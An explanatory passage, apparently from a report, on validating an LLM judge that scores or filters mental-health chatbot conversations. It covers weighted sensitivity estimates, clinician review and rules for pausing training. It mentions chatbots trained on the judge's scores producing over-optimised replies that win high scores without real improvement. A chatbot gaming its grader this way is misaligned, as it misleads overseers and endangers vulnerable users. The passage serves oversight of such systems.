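The judge's estimated sensitivity is 67% (1,000 ÷ 1,490), after weighting the sample because each passed conversation in it represents far more conversations than each flagged one. Without weighting, the figure would be 96%, since the judge flagged 100 of the 104 harmful conversations that the clinicians found. The weighted estimate depends on only four missed cases, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 88%.

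Clinicians can narrow that range by reading more of the passed conversations in which harm is likely, such as those that mention self-harm or that a second judge flagged. The developer must record how likely each conversation was to be sampled so that the weights stay correct. If the chatbot has trained on the judge's scores, clinicians should also read some of the highest-scoring conversations, because over-optimised replies are concentrated among them.

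Reading 1,000 conversations takes a clinician weeks, so a developer can use a smaller sample for routine checks and the full sample for major changes. The developer should keep some of the rated conversations out of all training and prompt-writing, or the judge's instructions will gradually become tailored to the conversations used to test it.

### When to stop using the judge

Developers should set the limits before they see the results, and the limits should depend on what the judge does.

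For a **filter**, the developer might require a sensitivity of at least 80% for serious harm. Suppose that clinicians find 40 seriously harmful conversations in an unweighted test, and the judge catches 30. Its sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 86%. The interval includes 80%, so the test doesn't settle whether the judge meets the requirement. Because a miss could lead to a death, the developer should have to show that the filter is good enough. The judge would need to catch at least 37 of the 40 for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

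A developer who stops a filter needs a fallback, such as the previous version of the judge or a human reviewer for conversations on dangerous topics, so that replies aren't all sent unchecked. A single missed case of imminent suicide risk should prompt an immediate investigation, even if the judge's overall sensitivity is acceptable.

A sensible rule is to pause training when the judge's scores have risen at two successive checks but clinicians' ratings have not, or when clinicians find more safety violations than before. The developer can then return to the last version that clinicians rated as an improvement and repair the judge or rubric before continuing. Under this rule, the training in *TherapyGym* could have continued, because the experts found better skills and fewer violations. The gap between the experts' and the judge's violation counts would still justify reading more conversations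 before continuing.

A developer who uses the judge to compare chatbots should withdraw a ranking if clinicians reverse it, or if correcting for the judge's error rate on each chatbot removes the difference between them. A judge that fails this test may still be useful for finding conversations for a person to read.
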